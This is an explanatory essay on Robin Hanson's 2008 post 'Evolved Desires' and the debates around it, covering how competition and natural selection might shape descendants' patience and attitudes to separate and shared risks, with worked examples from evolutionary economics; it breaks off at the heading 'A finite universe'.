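# Robin Hanson's "Evolved Desires" (2008): what values competition selects in descendants

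## What did Hanson argue, and where did the argument come from?

The economist Robin Hanson published *Evolved Desires*, a short essay on what future beings will want, on his blog, Overcoming Bias, on 5 December 2008. He argued that if many rival powers share the future, natural selection will work on them much as it has on animals, so those whose wants lead them to leave more descendants will make up more of the population over time. He thought theorists already had the mathematics to describe such wants, and he made three predictions, one about patience and two about risk.

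Hanson begins by dividing possible futures roughly in two. Either a *singleton*, meaning a single integrated power, will decide the future of everything, or several powers will compete, each choosing how to perpetuate itself. Under a singleton, nobody outgrows anybody else unless the singleton allows it, so the future depends on what the singleton wants rather than on selection. If powers compete, some ways of perpetuating oneself work better than others, and the lineages that use them eventually dominate. (A lineage is all the descendants or copies of one ancestor that carry its heritable traits.) Someone who can work out which ways win can therefore infer what the eventual winners want, without knowing who they are.

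Hanson calls this the key feature of a competitive future, since forecasting is very hard without knowing what creatures want. He also wanted to inform a choice. People may have some say in whether the future is a singleton or a competition, and in what kind of competition, and they can choose better if they know what sort of creature each would produce. Hanson does not make that choice in the essay.

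### How selection can act on a preference

In this literature, a preference is a pattern in what a creature chooses, whether or not the creature thinks about the future. Hanson (1997) made this point in *Re: Evolved Preferences* to a reader who doubted that children look ahead. Children spend nearly all their time on learning that benefits them years later, and that is enough for them to count as patient under the theory.

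Suppose such a pattern passes from parent to offspring, and two asexual lineages start out equal in number. One eats slightly less of its harvest and plants slightly more, so its growth factor (the number that multiplies its size each generation) is 2 percent larger. After 350 generations it outnumbers the other by about a thousand to one, and the population is almost entirely savers even though no individual changed its mind.

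Economists describe preferences over uncertain outcomes by *expected utility*. They assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, and multiply it by the outcome's probability. The sum of these products is the option's expected utility, and a creature picks the option with the highest sum. Its attitude to risk depends on the rule that turns outcomes into utilities. In the comments under Hanson's essay, a reader, Wei Dai, used a gamble to show how much this rule matters. A creature can either leave 100 offspring for certain or take an even chance of leaving 1 or 1,000.

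A creature with *linear preferences* is neutral to risk because it values twice as many descendants exactly twice as much. It values the gamble at ½ × 1 + ½ × 1,000 = 500.5, about five times the sure 100, so it gambles. A creature with *logarithmic preferences* is averse to risk because it values each doubling equally, and going from 100 to 200 is worth no more to it than going from 1 to 2. Using base-10 logarithms, the sure 100 has a utility of 2 and the gamble has a utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, so the creature declines the gamble. It would prefer any certain number above about 32 to the gamble.

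### The three predictions

On patience, Hanson argues that sexually reproducing creatures value a resource half as much if it arrives a generation later, because by then only relatives who share half their genes can use it. Asexual creatures don't have this reason to discount, though both kinds discount more when the population is growing. He infers that asexual creatures have a substantial advantage wherever discounting matters.

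Hanson's predictions about risk depend on whether the members of a lineage face a risk separately or together. A *separate risk* falls on each member independently, as a car accident roughly does. Hanson expects evolved creatures to bear such risks calmly, because the lineage does equally well whichever members leave the descendants. They would be "completely indifferent" to a tournament among their own kin. He expects them to be strongly averse to a *shared risk*, such as a global catastrophe, which strikes all members at once. He argues that selection robustly favors creatures with logarithmic preferences over their lineage's short-run success, even if doubling that success now would exactly double it in the distant future.

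Hanson gives patience and separate risks one paragraph each. He devotes most of the essay to defending the logarithm, which Carl Shulman, a regular participant in the blog's debates, had disputed.

### The messages of 1997

Hanson had worked out most of this argument eleven years earlier. On 15 April 1997 he sent a message titled *Evolved Preferences* to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. If people like us dominated a rich and powerful civilization, he wrote, they would value what we value, and we would probably approve of what they did about space exploration, science, individual freedom or the preservation of nature. He then asked, "But will our future descendants want what we want?", since evolutionary pressure might change the distribution of values on the way.

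Hanson offered two papers as a guide. He summarized Lawrence Blume and David Easley's "Evolution and Market Behavior" (1992) as dealing with the investment habits that asexual reproduction selects. The winners have logarithmic utility of wealth and discount the future as little as possible. They use Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, and their beliefs are closest to the truth as measured by relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

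Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart's "Malthusian Selection of Preferences" (1990) tried to infer which discount rates had been in equilibrium among tribal humans. In a stable population, sexual reproduction should on average produce discounting by a factor of two per generation, which Hanson thought fitted historic interest rates. Rates differ widely by age and sex, with young males discounting the future heavily while children and men over 35 do not. Hanson himself conjectured that young males should also seek risk, and that they should be more optimistic than the evidence warrants because a man who thinks well of his prospects can more easily fool young women into thinking well of them too.

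Hanson himself made the step from these papers to a forecast, and he supported it with one sentence. Sexual reproduction exchanges information by mixing the genes of two parents. Hanson argued that as people get better at exchanging information in other ways, the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should win out. He concluded that the future belongs to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", quite unlike the impatient, risk-taking young men of science fiction. This is weak support for such a large conclusion. It rests on the assumptions that sexual reproduction persists because it exchanges information, and that once people can do this by other means, the difference in patience will determine which form of reproduction prevails.

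Hanson's first message had predicted that sexual reproduction would produce only slight risk aversion, except in small populations. Less than three hours later, he corrected this in a second message with the same title, which distinguished two sorts of risk. A large population, he wrote, should show very little aversion to risks that fall on individuals separately, but strong, logarithmic aversion to risks that its members share. He suggested that this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, ecological collapse or a plague like AIDS, and he cited a 1996 paper by the economist Arthur Robson. The 2008 essay keeps this distinction and the example of car accidents. It omits the Bayesians and the overconfident young men, and it opens with the singleton instead of the question of whether our descendants will share our values.

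Readers of the list liked the forecast, and one said it resembled the patient, cautious immortals of much science fiction. Hanson replied that those immortals lack something else the models predict, growth "as fast as possible". He compared the creatures in the models to grey goo (runaway swarms of tiny self-copying devices) and Von Neumann machines (machines that build copies of themselves). Patience here means reinvesting everything, and a population of perfectly patient creatures would expand as fast as its surroundings allow.

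Another reader asked about memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind. Hanson conceded that the papers he had cited were abstract models of simple evolution and did not cover genes and ideas evolving together, but he suggested that one could try to fit memes into them. A gene has a 50 percent chance of being passed to each child. If a meme has only a 10 percent chance of surviving in the future host that would benefit from today's sacrifice, then selection on memes should favor more impatience than selection on genes does.

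The next day, Anders Sandberg suggested that a civilization expanding through space would come to hold different values in different places, with rapid colonizers near the edge and careful Bayesians at the core, where resources are limited and growth is mostly growth in information. Hanson replied in *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997) that if the core and edge can make contracts with each other, wealth should grow at the same rate in both, because investors at the core will fund the edge whenever it offers better returns, and will receive the payoffs. If the regions are cut off, selection acts in each separately, but the results he had cited do not depend on the local growth rate, so he expected careful Bayesians in both. He also expected selection to favor creatures that choose where to live by the growth they expect there. Once such creatures dominate, it is no longer obvious whether to head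 out and face heavy competition or stay home with few others.

In the same message, he explained why sexual reproduction, rather than death, makes creatures impatient. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, but a creature that dies to make room for another with all its selected traits loses nothing in evolutionary terms. He also warned a reader against assuming that a risk-averse creature would put its savings in government bonds, because the right investment depends on its price and on how large the risk really is.

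### The debate of November 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, starting in mid-November 2008, over whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world. *Evolved Desires* is chapter 40 of the book. Hanson preferred to reason about emulations, software that reproduces how a particular human brain works. An emulation's owners can copy it. He expected fierce competition among the firms that make emulations, with enough know-how leaking between them to keep any single firm from taking over.

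Shulman doubted that competition would last. He argued in the comments that a state or firm could choose a few loyal and able people as templates and run millions of copies that all start with the same aims. It would then have a cartel more cohesive than any in history, and perhaps a singleton. Hanson was not persuaded that copies would stay united, and pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

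Shulman extended the argument in two guest posts. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", on 22 November, he reasoned that once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wage, only computing hardware limits the size of its research staff, and a project with enough hardware could set off an explosion of improvement. The next day, in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", he granted Hanson's competitive scenario, in which owners copy emulations until wages fall close to subsistence. Copies of a slightly more productive template can then outbid the others for hardware and replace them. Shulman imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, who know that cheaper copies of Bob are about to displace them because their programming language has gone out of use. He argued that if emulations are so controllable that whole lineages submit to being replaced, someone could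 also use controlled emulations to impose a singleton, and that if they are not, the human owners of capital will probably lose that capital.

Here the market selects among copies, but Shulman was asking whether the arrangement could last, not yet what the surviving copies would want. Yudkowsky (2008) came closer to that question a week later in *Singletons Rule OK*. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", which means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A superintelligent AI could be one, and so could a federated world government with its own military. Yudkowsky found the alternative "obviously abhorrent" because rivals would waste most of the universe on seizing and defending resources, and would degenerate into creatures that do little but replicate. He based this picture partly on Hanson's own papers on interstellar colonization. Hanson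 replied that people might well want a singleton if they could choose which sort, but that he feared the total war it might take to create one.

In the comments, Shulman predicted that creatures that evolved under hard competition will not punish those who abuse the helpless if doing so puts them at a disadvantage. This is the kind of prediction Hanson would soon recommend making. Shulman also pointed out that Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a widely shared moral code with provisions for its own defense. Another reader objected that we would then already be living in one. The two futures are therefore less distinct than the essay's opening suggests, though Hanson calls the distinction only a first approximation.

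*Evolved Desires* followed five days after Yudkowsky's post and is more general than the dispute it came out of. Hanson writes about "creatures" throughout and never mentions emulations. He mentions artificial intelligence once, near the end, when he remarks on how an intelligence "(artificial or otherwise)" might infer its very long-term preferences from its shorter-term ones. Applying his predictions to emulations or AIs requires assuming that they copy themselves, pass on their wants, and compete long enough for selection to act on them.

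The essay quotes Shulman twice without giving a source. The notes in Hanson and Yudkowsky trace both passages to private posts of November 2008 on Shulman's own blog, Reflective Disequilibria: "Zero and Non-zero-sum Games for Humans", and "Evolutionary Selection of Preferences", which he wrote after Hanson had pointed him to a 2003 paper by the economist Hans-Werner Sinn. (Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, which covers only public work, has just the two guest posts for that month.)

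Hanson later explained in the comments that he had been answering claims by Shulman and others that evolution would bring "terrible wars over the solar system". Shulman's example shows why the shape of a utility curve could affect whether lineages go to war. A lineage with linear preferences is indifferent between peacefully holding a hundredth of the accessible resources and a 1 percent chance of taking all of them by force, so it would attack if the chance rose to 2 percent. If losing meant extinction, a lineage with logarithmic preferences would keep its hundredth unless victory were certain, because the logarithm falls without limit as the number of descendants approaches zero.

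## Would competition make descendants patient, and careless of risks their relatives do not share?

Hanson's figure of one half per generation comes from following a single gene. Suppose a mother carries a rare gene that makes her save a bushel of grain for her two children instead of eating it. On average one child inherits the gene, but she cannot tell which, so she feeds both, and half the grain goes to a child without it. A bushel for the children therefore spreads the gene only as much as half a bushel for herself. Saving the grain spreads the gene more than eating it only if the grain more than doubles before the children use it. If a generation lasts 28 years, that takes a return of about 2.5 percent a year.

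A creature that copies itself passes all its traits to every copy, so whatever it saves for its descendants goes to creatures that share all its traits. In a population of constant size where nobody dies early, such a creature gains from saving at any return above zero. If the best available investment returns 1 percent a year, the copying lineage makes the investment and the sexual one does not. This is the advantage Hanson had in mind.

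### How patient?

Alan Rogers worked out the case of sexual reproduction in 1994. He considered a mother who saves for the day when her daughter will be as old as the mother is now. Mother and daughter have the same reproductive prospects at the moments being compared, so the calculation depends only on relatedness and population growth. Rogers assumed that neither population nor income grows, and calculated an interest rate of about 2 percent a year.

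Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, show that Rogers's interest rate does not generally follow. A mother of 20 can save for her newborn daughter's twentieth birthday, and a mother of 30 for her newborn's thirtieth. Both gifts fit Rogers's description, but the first mother is indifferent to saving a little more at 3.5 percent, where money doubles in 20 years, and the second at 2.3 percent, where it doubles in 30. No single rate can leave both indifferent, so most such gifts will be either zero or as large as possible. Robson and Szentes also construct an example in which creatures live for at most three periods and have income in only one. Parents do save for their children, but the return they require depends on how much food improves survival at each age as well as on relatedness. At the returns assumed in the example, parents make none of the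 gifts on which Rogers based his rate.

They accept that a relatedness of one half matters, but the exact rate does not hold, and the match with historic interest rates that had impressed Hanson in 1997 is much less persuasive. The halving also applies only to gifts, since a sexual creature that saves for its own old age shares all its genes with the beneficiary. The longer creatures live, therefore, the less their way of reproducing should affect their patience.

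Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, model asexual creatures and find two reasons to discount that remain even with copying. A creature may die before it can use what it has saved, and in a growing population an offspring born next year will be a smaller share of the total than one born today. The discount rate is the sum of the death rate and the growth rate, so 2 percent mortality and 1 percent growth make 3 percent a year. Hanson allowed for growth in passing, but in a rapidly expanding future growth would outweigh everything else. A lineage that could double every month could grow 4,096-fold in a year, so it should turn down any one-year investment that returns less than 4,096 times the outlay.

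Population growth must have averaged almost zero over the 1.8 million years of human evolution, which leaves only mortality to set the rate at which people discount the future. Robson and Robalino put mortality at perhaps 2 percent a year, but estimates of people's discount rates are often higher. They explain the gap by shared catastrophes. Among the Ache, hunter-gatherers of Paraguay, a woman in her prime bears about 0.15 daughters a year. If women did so from age 15 to 45 and nobody died, the population would grow by about 5.5 percent a year. Ordinary deaths cancel 2 percentage points of this growth. A catastrophe that has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year, and kills 97 percent of the population, would on average cancel the remaining 3.5 points.

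Such a catastrophe adds at most one percentage point to a person's yearly chance of dying, but it lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 points. It shrinks thrifty and spendthrift lineages in the same proportion, so it does not change which is ahead. That depends on how they fare in the years between catastrophes, when the population grows by 3.5 percent a year and 2 percent of people die, which together give a discount rate of 5.5 percent. Collins makes the same point in *Impatience and aggregate risk* with a population that doubles every year unless disaster strikes, arguing that people should discount for the doubling because it is "the one scenario that matters".

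The arithmetic is correct, but catastrophes on this scale are hard to believe in. One per century for 1.8 million years would make 18,000. Robson and Robalino think events with a 1 percent chance could escape notice in the geological record, but they cite genetic evidence of only one collapse, somewhat less than a million years ago, in which our ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000. Their alternative, a catastrophe that kills half the population, would have to strike every 20 years on average. Their calculation shows how impatient shared disasters could make an asexual species. It also weakens the link Hanson draws between copying and patience, because creatures that copy themselves should be impatient too if the future brings repeated crashes followed by fast recoveries.

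### Separate and shared risks

Suppose each creature leaves either 1 offspring or 4, with equal chances, and then dies. If each creature's risk is separate, about half the members of a large lineage leave 1 and half leave 4 in every generation, so the lineage grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation. If the whole lineage shares the risk, it stays the same size in some generations and quadruples in others. One generation of each kind multiplies it by 4, which is a factor of 2 per generation. A lineage that shares the risk and quadruples in ten of 20 generations grows from one member to about a million. Average growth under separate risk would produce about 91 million, even though each creature faces the same odds in both cases.

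A lineage whose members each left 2.2 offspring for certain would outgrow the one with the shared risk and fall behind the one with the separate risk. Selection should therefore produce creatures that refuse the shared gamble in exchange for a sure 2.2 and accept the separate one. Robson set out the general result in the 1996 paper that Hanson had cited. As Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, summarize it, selection favors the highest average number of offspring when risks are separate, and the highest average logarithm when they are shared. (A few extremely lucky histories pull the average size of the lineage under shared risk far above its typical size, and this is what Dai and Hanson went on to dispute.)

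Neutrality toward risks that relatives do not share applies to the number of offspring, not to food or money. If a second meal adds less to a creature's expected offspring than the first, the creature should refuse to bet its only meal on an even chance of winning another, even though its relatives do not share the risk. Dai wrote in the comments that people are plainly averse to risking their wealth, but that diminishing returns explain this without any aversion to risk in the number of descendants.

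Evolved creatures should mind car accidents more than Hanson's contests among kin, because a fatal accident takes a member from the lineage, while in a contest one member's loss is another's gain. Even so, a creature should avoid accidents only as much as the average loss justifies. It should accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying for anything that raises its expected offspring by more than a thousandth. If ten copies each stake a field in a contest and the winner takes all ten, the lineage still has ten fields. Copies should not mind if somebody has rigged the contest, but sisters should, because they share only half their genes. The lineage does lose if the contest uses up resources, or if one owner of ten fields raises fewer offspring than ten owners of one field each.

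Global catastrophes are less straightforward than Hanson's treatment suggests. In Robson's model, only the lineages that accept a gamble suffer when it goes badly. A disaster that kills the same fraction of every lineage leaves their relative numbers unchanged, so it cannot select for fear unless fearful creatures are more likely to survive, for instance because they built shelters. A lineage that worked to prevent the disaster would use its own resources, while its rivals would get the same protection without contributing. Selection could therefore produce creatures that are very afraid of global catastrophe but do little to prevent it.

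### Do risks stay shared?

Dai objected that hardly any risk stays shared as a lineage grows, because its members can move to different parts of the world or live in different ways. He imagined a population that splits in two whenever it reaches a certain size, each part then having its own luck. Suppose a group of 1,000 always shares one outcome, but a group that grows to 4,000 divides into four groups of 1,000 with independent luck. Each group then behaves like the single creature in the example that leaves 1 or 4 offspring. The number of groups grows on average by a factor of 2.5, and once there are many, the penalty for shared risk disappears. The only risks Dai could think of that our ancestors could not have escaped by spreading out were events like a supernova or a huge asteroid strike, and if one of those killed everybody, caution would have made no difference.

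Hanson replied that any risk divides into a shared part and a separate part, and that preferences can treat the two differently. A harvest, for example, depends partly on the weather across a region and partly on each farmer's luck. One can find the long-run growth rate of a lineage of farmers by averaging their offspring within each kind of year, taking the logarithm of each average, and then averaging the logarithms over the years. The first step averages out the farmers' individual luck, so only the risk from weather lowers the growth rate. Since everyone agreed about the separate part, Hanson thought it natural to study a model in which all risk is shared.

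His reply establishes what attitude selection should favor toward shared risk, but it gives no reason to think that much shared risk exists, which was Dai's complaint. Dai gave good reasons to expect the shared part to shrink as a lineage spreads, but he assumed that its branches become independent. Another reader pointed out that parasites and diseases spread more easily through dense, uniform populations, so this danger increases with the size of the lineage. Dai answered that even risk-neutral creatures would defend themselves against parasites. They may, but an epidemic would still be a risk the branches share, and a lineage of identical copies would be particularly exposed to one.

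Dai also concluded that no fixed rule for valuing descendants would give the right choice every time, because the shared part differs from one risk to the next. He thought it more accurate to say that evolution selects strategies. Robson and Robalino reach a similar view by a different argument. They argue that when risks are shared, a creature's best choice depends on how other creatures fare in the same circumstances as well as on its own prospects.

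Splitting into very small groups can instead favor aversion to risk, because a neutral attitude to separate risks depends on numbers large enough for good and bad luck to average out. In the simulations in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze 2013), aversion to gambles with the same average payoff as a safe choice evolved only in populations of fewer than 1,000, or in larger ones divided into groups of around 150. The gamble also had to be rare and have a large effect on the creature's reproductive success. So the prediction of carelessness about separate risks applies to large lineages, and Dai's splitting removes risk aversion only if the lineage ends up with many groups that are not tiny.

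A lineage can also divide a shared risk without moving anywhere, if its members choose differently. Suppose each member can either leave 2 offspring for certain or join a shared gamble that gives every participant 1 or 4 with equal odds. If all choose alike, the lineage's long-run growth factor is 2 per generation, whichever option they choose. If half gamble, the lineage averages 3 offspring per member in good generations and 1.5 in bad ones, which gives a growth factor of about 2.12. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, prove that a population grows fastest when its members' attitudes to risk vary. They range from members neutral to shared risk, who would give up this gamble only for a sure 2.5 offspring, to members who would settle for a sure 1.6. Hanson's logarithmic creature, who would settle for 2, falls between them, so the fastest-growing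 lineage would contain some creatures bolder than he predicted and some more timid.

### When the difference disappears

In Robson's model, creatures breed once, all at the same time. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes found that when births and deaths instead occur continuously, selection makes creatures as neutral to shared risk as to separate risk. In their model, the risk affects the growth rate. A whole population that grows at 2 percent a year half the time and 6 percent the other half grows as much in the long run as one that grows at a steady 4 percent.

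Robson and Samuelson show that this does not contradict Robson's result. Multiplying by 1 or by 4 is the same gamble as growing at a continuously compounded rate of 0 or 139 percent per generation. The average rate, 69 percent, corresponds to a growth factor of 2, while the average factor is 2.5. The gamble is therefore as good as a sure factor of 2 but worse than a sure factor of 2.5. The comparison that matters is with the sure alternative a creature could actually have, which depends on its life cycle.

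Robatto and Szentes are right that the aversion disappears if creatures can breed from birth and never stop, and if fertility and mortality do not depend on age. Robson and Samuelson find that a delay before maturity brings it back, because newborns cannot immediately contribute to growth in a good period. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is logarithmic, the aversion is 0.66 with maturity at 15 and about six children per woman, roughly as in poorer modern societies. It approaches 1 as the delay lengthens. Some aversion also returns if fertility ends at some age.

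Shared risk can even be an advantage. Robson and Samuelson show that when conditions change rarely, small shared swings in the fertility of young adults speed up growth, while swings at older ages slow it. They infer that people should seek shared risks to income when young and avoid them later, and they note that people do seem to move out of the stock market as they age. In a later paper, *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds* (2022), they assume that a creature needs a minimum of resources to reproduce at all, and find that selection can then favor arbitrarily high aversion to shared risk.

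This is awkward for Hanson, because creatures that copy themselves, and whose copies can immediately do the same, come closest to the case where shared and unshared risks affect growth equally. But that result applies only to swings in birth and death rates. A catastrophe that kills 97 percent of a lineage at once still reduces its growth far more than the same average number of deaths spread over time, however early its members breed. For rapid copiers, Hanson's prediction holds best for sudden disasters and is weakest for ordinary good and bad years.

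### A laboratory test

Robson and Robalino conclude that theory alone cannot settle which model fits humans. They describe an experiment that Ryan Oprea and Robalino reported in 2024. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, and then a laser fired at a random height. The subject earned a fixed amount per box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25.

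Every subject did the task alone and then in one of three social versions. In the LEAD version, the subject's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and one laser shot decided the outcome for all 31. In POS, the subject saw the stacks of 30 others, chose only for herself, and faced the same shot as they did. NEG was identical except that her stack hung from the ceiling, so a shot that ruined the others tended to spare her. For any number of boxes, her chances were the same in every version, so a person who cares only about her own payoffs should always stack the same number.

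Subjects stacked 19.5 boxes on average when alone. They took less risk in LEAD, by a statistically significant margin. They also took significantly less risk in POS, where their choices affected nobody else, so discomfort about gambling with other people's money may not explain the drop in LEAD. In NEG they took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference was not significant. The NEG result counts against the idea that merely seeing other people's stacks made subjects cautious in POS.

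The pattern fits Robson's model better than Robatto and Szentes's, but the effect is small. Robson and Robalino use the choices to measure risk attitude on a scale where 1 is risk-neutral and lower numbers are more risk-averse. The measure was 0.738 when subjects were alone and 0.0118 lower in LEAD, a drop they compare to the difference between men and women. On the utility curve they use, this drop moves the best choice by about a fifth of a box.

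The subjects were also not a lineage. They shared a laser with 30 other participants, and in a large population correlation with so few people has almost no effect on growth. Robson and Robalino suggest that evolution may have left people with a rule of thumb that applies in small groups as well. If so, the rule's effect is faint, and much smaller than the contrast Hanson drew between terror of a catastrophe and mild concern about a car accident.

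## Does selection favor logarithmic preferences over shared risks?

Hanson defended logarithmic preferences by citing a theorem by Sinn about which lineages outgrow the rest. He also gave his own formula for how a creature that cares only about the distant future should treat the next short period. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but some of them fit a competitive future badly. The formula is wrong for most of the preferences Hanson meant it to cover.

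### Sinn's proof

Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, compares two lineages that choose among the same options in every generation. All members of a lineage make the same choice and share one outcome. One lineage always takes the option whose growth factor has the highest expected logarithm. The other follows a different rule, and the expected logarithm of its growth factor is lower in every generation by at least some fixed amount, however small.

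A lineage's size is its starting size multiplied by the growth factor of every generation since. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the law of large numbers applies. The first lineage's average lead, measured in logarithms, grows in proportion to the number of generations, while typical random swings grow only with the square root of that number. Sinn uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its average, to show that the chance of the first lineage being behind approaches zero. He then shows that its lead almost certainly keeps growing, so the rival's size as a fraction of the winner's also approaches zero. According to Sinn, earlier writers, including himself, had claimed this result, called selective dominance, but had proved only that the logarithmic type ends up ahead.

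The shared gamble from the previous section gives every member of a lineage 1 or 4 offspring. A lineage that takes a sure 2.2 instead is typically about 14,000 times larger after 100 generations, which is nearly 3,000 years for humans. Yet even then, the gambling lineage is still ahead about one time in ten. After 1,000 generations, its chance of being ahead falls to about seven in a million. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports the same problem for investors. The logarithmic strategy can take a very long time to outperform others in risky ventures, though a moderate number of plays may be enough when risk is low.

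One step of the proof needs repair. Sinn limits the variance of the difference between the two growth factors, but the argument uses the variance of the difference between their logarithms. If a growth factor sometimes comes very close to zero, its logarithm can vary enormously while the factor hardly changes. The fix is to limit the variance of the logarithms instead.

The other assumptions matter more. Luck must be independent from one generation to the next, although Hanson pointed out that periods within a block can be correlated if the blocks are independent of each other. The lineage must share its risks fully however large it grows, which Dai thought unrealistic. Time must be unlimited, and neither lineage may affect the other's growth.

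Sinn also excludes extinction from the main proof, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Before the proof, he argues that a lineage that accepts some fixed chance of dying out in every generation will eventually die out, however fast it grows in the meantime, so one that never takes such a chance will outlast it. But if every option carries some risk of wiping out the lineage, the expected logarithm is minus infinity for all of them and can't be used to rank them.

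Small lineages face this problem even when each member's luck is independent of the others'. Levy's *Evolution of Risk Aversion* compares two lineages whose members either leave a fixed number of offspring or leave none. Each member of the first has a 70 percent chance of leaving 2, and each member of the second has a 20 percent chance of leaving 9. The second lineage has the higher average, 1.8 offspring against 1.4. But if each lineage begins with a single founder, the second has a 16 percent chance of lasting forever, compared with 57 percent for the first.

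### Hanson's formula

Sinn's theorem concerns which behavior spreads. In *Evolved Desires*, Hanson also argued from the creature's own point of view. He imagined creatures that care only about their lineage's share of the Hubble volume, roughly the observable universe, in a trillion years. If that final success is the product of many short-run factors, he wrote, their preferences over each factor "quickly approach log", whatever their attitude to risk in the final outcome, within a wide range. He wrote this as

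U(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(r_N),

where U is the value of the final outcome, each r is the growth factor of one period, and u is the value the creature places on a single period's growth. For most U, he claimed, u comes close to the logarithm when N is large.

Dai could not see how Hanson had derived this. If U(x) = x, doubling the first growth factor doubles the left side but adds an amount to the right side that does not depend on the other factors, so the two sides cannot be equal. The equation holds exactly only if U is logarithmic, because only then does doubling one factor always add the same amount. Hanson's explanation suggests he meant only that a creature could choose correctly in each period by maximizing the expected value of u.

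The looser claim fails too. Suppose U(x) = x^a for some positive number a. If periods are independent, the expected value of the whole product raised to the power a is the product of the expected values of r₁^a, r₂^a, and so on. The creature therefore does best by maximizing the expected value of r^a in each period, regardless of the number of periods, N.

In Dai's choice between 100 offspring for certain and an even chance of 1 or 1,000, the decision depends on a. A linear creature (a = 1) compares 100 with 500.5 and gambles. A creature with a = ½ compares 10 with about 16.3 and also gambles. A creature takes the sure 100 only if a is below about 0.21, and lengthening the future does not change that threshold.

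Hanson nevertheless told Yudkowsky, in an exchange they later reprinted, that even linear final preferences converge to logarithmic ones over each step. Yudkowsky accepted this and drew the awkward conclusion that selection cannot favor either kind of creature if linear and logarithmic creatures behave alike at every step. That inference is valid, but its premise is false. Linear creatures take gambles that logarithmic creatures refuse, so selection can favor one over the other.

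Economists have results of the kind Hanson needed, called turnpike theorems. Mossin proved the first for investment portfolios in 1968. Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, explains that if an investor's utility resembles a power function when wealth is large, the best strategy approaches the one for that power function as the investment horizon lengthens. The gap between the two strategies typically shrinks exponentially with the length of the horizon. Logarithmic utility is the case where the exponent a = 0.

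*Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) gives the precise condition. The value of a little extra wealth must fall off like x^(a−1) as wealth x increases, and the safe asset must keep growing without limit. Hanson's conclusion requires a to be zero, so that each further doubling of an already large fortune adds about the same utility. A creature with U(x) = log x − 1/x is especially cautious when poor, but it meets this requirement and acts like a logarithmic one over a long enough horizon. If instead U(x) = log x + 0.001√x, the square root eventually outweighs the logarithm, so over a long enough horizon the creature acts as if a were ½. A wide range of final preferences therefore leads to simple short-run preferences, but these need not be logarithmic. Hanson's own example also fails the growth condition, since a share of the Hubble volume cannot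 exceed one.

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades making a similar complaint about investors who maximize expected log wealth, a rule called the Kelly strategy. He objected that it maximizes expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and that no run of bets is long enough to guarantee a good result. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the strategy but grants both points. In one of his simulations, an investor following the strategy starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 percent of the stake. Over 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was 17,269, but 130 runs ended with no gain and the worst ended with 18. Investors who staked half as much had a median of 8,043 and failed to gain in only 46 runs. Ziemba notes that half stakes roughly suit someone with the utility function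 U(x) = −1/x. A long series of bets gives such a person no reason to move to full stakes.

### What counts as being selected?

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Dai extended his gamble to 3,000 periods, with everyone who gambles in a period sharing the same luck. The cautious lineage multiplies by 100 each period and reaches 100³⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. The expected size of the gambling lineage is 500.5³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁰⁹⁸, which is larger by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

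But a typical history has about 1,500 wins, which leaves the gamblers at 10⁴⁵⁰⁰, a tiny fraction of their rivals' total. To finish ahead, they must win more than 2,000 times, which has a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶. Nearly all of the average comes from histories in which they lose no more than about ten times in 3,000, and these have a combined probability below 10⁻⁸⁷⁰.

Dai concluded that Hanson's formula was wrong and that Sinn's mathematics was still valid. Selection favors logarithmic preferences if "selected" means almost certain to make up nearly the whole population, but linear preferences if it means having the most descendants on average over all possible histories. Sinn had drawn the same distinction and dismissed the comparison of expected population sizes because it "has little meaning for natural selection".

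For Hanson's purpose, Sinn was right to dismiss a type that prevails once in 10⁷⁵ histories, because forecasting what the winners will want requires knowing who will probably win. Dai gave a simpler case in which both types get what they value. Suppose the universe can hold either 10¹⁰⁰ or 10²⁰⁰ creatures, and the larger capacity has a probability of 0.0001. Two lineages fight a war in which each must prepare for one capacity or the other, and the one that guesses correctly wins. The linear lineage prepares for the large universe, since a 0.0001 chance of 10²⁰⁰ descendants gives it 10¹⁹⁶ expected descendants. The logarithmic lineage prepares for the small one and wins with probability 0.9999.

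A commenter named Hal related the example to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome the theory allows happens in some branch of reality. The gamblers keep winning in rare branches, and those branches contain so many gamblers that they dominate the average over all branches. Hal asked whether people should then expect to find themselves risk-neutral, and whether their apparent risk aversion is evidence about many worlds or about how to reason from one's own existence. Dai found the idea attractive but decided it was too good to be true, and he also doubted that people are risk-averse about descendants.

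### A finite universe

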